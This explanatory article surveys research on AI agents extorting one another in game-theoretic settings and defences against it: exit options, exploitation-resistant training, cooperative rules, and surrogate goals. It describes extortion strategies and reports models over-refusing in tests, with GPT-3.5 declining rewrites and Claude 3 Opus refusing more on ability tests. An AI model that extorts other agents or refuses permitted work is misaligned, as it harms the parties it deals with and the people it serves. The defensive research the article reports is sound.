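A victim's ability to leave limits what an extorter can demand. By the earlier formula, a fully cooperative victim earns an average of (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ), so the largest factor χ it should accept is the one that makes this average equal to what it could earn elsewhere.

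| Victim's average elsewhere | Largest χ worth accepting |
|---|---|
| **1.5** | 6.00 |
| **2.0** | 2.67 |
| **2.5** | 1.56 |
| **2.9** | 1.09 |

A market with many fair partners would therefore offer little opportunity for extortion if switching partners is easy. But the option to leave protects only those who have alternatives. In the human experiment with replaceable partners, only the central player had them. An agent that depends on a single supplier or platform is as unprotected as the partners in that experiment.

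### Training agents to be fair or hard to exploit

Rewarding an agent for everyone's payoff can stop it from extorting, as it did with M-FOS, but it can also leave the agent defenceless, as it did with the models that Piche and colleagues trained. Hammond and colleagues also argue that a protection that requires changing every agent's objective is unlikely to help if private, self-interested actors develop agents independently.

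Developers can instead train their own agents to resist exploitation. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) combined the agent's payoff with penalties for adversarial opponents' earnings above a fair benchmark, for harmful collusion, and for losses imposed on others. They tested the method on two small models, Gemma 4 E4B-it and Qwen 3.5-4B.

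In an eight-round prisoner's dilemma, Qwen's exploitability score fell from 5.00 to 1.25, while Gemma's did not improve. In a simple poker game, both models' scores reached zero, but Qwen's rose to 0.85 by the end of training, above its initial 0.71. The adversaries included a player that always defects, which is easier to resist than an extorter because it gives its victim no reason to cooperate. An agent that never cooperates would also be hard to exploit, so a low score is useful only if the agent also does well with cooperative partners.

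### Changing the rules

Rules that make cooperation pay could help even if every agent is selfish. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four such rules, using the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% and see up to three earlier rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners each round and see their new partner's record. A fuller version adds the records of the partner's earlier partners.
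- **Mediation:** Players can delegate their move to a mediator, which follows a public rule based on who else has delegated.
- **Contracts:** Players can agree on payments to one another that depend on what each does.

For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points.

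The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful models became more common.

| Rule | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| **Repetition** | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32.1% | Not calculated |
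| **Reputation, fuller records** | 22.7% | Not calculated |
| **Mediation** | 69.5% | 100.0% |
| **Contracts** | 80.1% | 99.9% |

Contracts worked best in the equal mix, but selection brought repetition and mediation to almost the same level. Reputation did much worse, and extra information made it even worse. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. If a good record brings so little benefit, the prospect of a bad one would do little to deter an extorter.

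These results show that rules can make selfish models cooperate, but not that rules prevent extortion. None of the six models was built to extort, and Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with more specialised agents to future work. Their payoff scale could also hide extortion. In their prisoner's dilemma, T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and the repeated game lasts long enough on average for a player to enforce χ = 3. If the victim always cooperated, the extorter would score 129% and the victim 43%, and their average of 86% would look like successful cooperation.

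Contracts produced unequal results. In the equal mix, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes overly nice in this setting. These results show that a rule can raise total payoffs without dividing them fairly, but they aren't evidence of extortion.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round. These outcomes can be unequal, and everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms.

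Mediation and contracts also need supporting institutions, such as a mediator everyone trusts or a way to enforce payments. Hammond and colleagues note that the law on AI agents' contractual obligations and liability for harm is still underdeveloped. Another option is to restrict the commitments agents can make. Clifton observes that the law typically doesn't let people strengthen a threat by arranging to be jailed if they fail to carry it out. Greater transparency could help by exposing dangerous commitments while they are being prepared, but it could also hurt by making finished ones more credible.

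### Surrogate goals

An owner can give an agent a surrogate goal, which makes it treat a harmless event, such as a threatener burning its own money, as if it were as bad as a real injury. The threatener can then threaten to cause that event instead of a real injury. If the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing.

Clifton shows this by adding a surrogate to the threat game. The table gives the owner's real payoff first and the threatener's second.

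| | Threat against the owner | Threat against the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives in** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| **Agent refuses and threatener carries out the threat** | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 |

Suppose the agent gives in to 60% of threats, whether they target its owner or the surrogate. The owner then loses an average of 7 points from threats against the owner and 3 from threats against the surrogate. The threatener gains an average of 2.20 points from threatening the owner and 2.24 from threatening the surrogate, so it has a slight reason to prefer the surrogate.

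The agent has to respond to threats against the surrogate in the same way as threats against the owner. If it gave in to only 10% of surrogate threats because it knew they were harmless, the threatener would lose an average of 1.21 points by making them and would go back to threatening the owner. The threatener also has to know about the surrogate and believe that the agent cares about it.

Surrogate goals reduce the damage from threats, but they don't stop extortion. In the example, the threatener still collects 5 points whenever the agent gives in. Clifton also warns that an agent might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, and then a third. If each had to be more attractive to threaten than the one before, the owner could give away much more.

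The method suits spoken threats better than strict extortion in the prisoner's dilemma. A threatener can burn money instead of attacking if both would cost it about the same. But an extorter that punishes by defecting earns more in that round than it would by cooperating, so it has no reason to burn money.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models using burning money as the surrogate. They had GPT-4 generate the 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn the same amount of its own money. The model could only give in or refuse.

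They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt:** The prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** Further training teaches the model to respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** One prompt asks the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second has it rewrite the threat as an ordinary one, and a third asks for a response to the rewritten version.
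- **Three steps with a trained translator:** This is the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

Because the prompts are separate, the model chooses its response without being told that the original threat was harmless. If the rewriting is accurate, the model should respond exactly as it would to an ordinary threat.

Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best. The three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did far worse. However, Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, though they also tested the prompting methods on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

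The tests for side effects used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. An agent with a surrogate goal should behave normally in these cases. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by slightly over 5%, or by more than 10% if the model could not reason before answering. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on general ability tests, mostly because the model refused more often. The other methods had little or no effect on those tests.

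The three-step method therefore offers the best balance. But the experiments tested only how the threatened agent responds, not whether a threatener would switch to the surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. Newer models could also produce different results, since all three tested models are several generations old.

### Fair punishment has the same form as extortion

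Most of these protections require an agent to say or show that it will punish bad treatment. Extortion is conditional in the same way. Tit-for-tat and the χ = 3 extorter both punish defection, but tit-for-tat shares the gains equally with a co-player that complies, while the extorter keeps most of them.

Training that penalises an agent for any harm to a co-player would therefore discourage fair punishment along with extortion. An instruction not to exploit others had this effect on Claude and GPT-4o in Pal and colleagues' experiments. Teaching cooperative habits by example can cause a similar problem. When Arumugam and colleagues trained Gemma to imitate expert strategies in a negotiation game, its exploitability score rose from 0.06 to 6.03 because it conceded too much. Across their eight combinations of model and game, such imitation made models easier to exploit in four and harder to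 exploit in the other four, although they write that it consistently made models easier to exploit.

Developers could instead penalise an agent for taking more than a fair share from a co-player that cooperates, and leave it free to punish one that doesn't. That would discourage the χ = 3 extorter but not tit-for-tat. Evaluators would need to observe the agent with both kinds of co-player, because they could not identify its strategy from its behaviour towards defectors alone.

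This works in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma because both players have the same payoffs, so an equal split is an obvious standard. In many real negotiations there is no such standard. Suppose two agents must divide 100 hours of computing time, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each hour is worth 2 points to agent A and 1 point to agent B. Clifton lists several published definitions of a good bargain, two of which give different answers here:

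| Definition | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximise the product of the gains** | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| **Make the smaller gain as large as possible** | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If A insists on 50 hours and B refuses to give up more than 33.3, each can see itself as defending a fair division and the other as an extorter. If both have committed to punishing unfairness, both will carry out their threats.

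Clifton describes a more careful commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other side rejects a particular split that benefits both. This still fails if the two agents have different splits in mind. They could instead commit to a bargaining procedure, such as taking turns making offers, which lets them settle on a split without first agreeing on what is fair.
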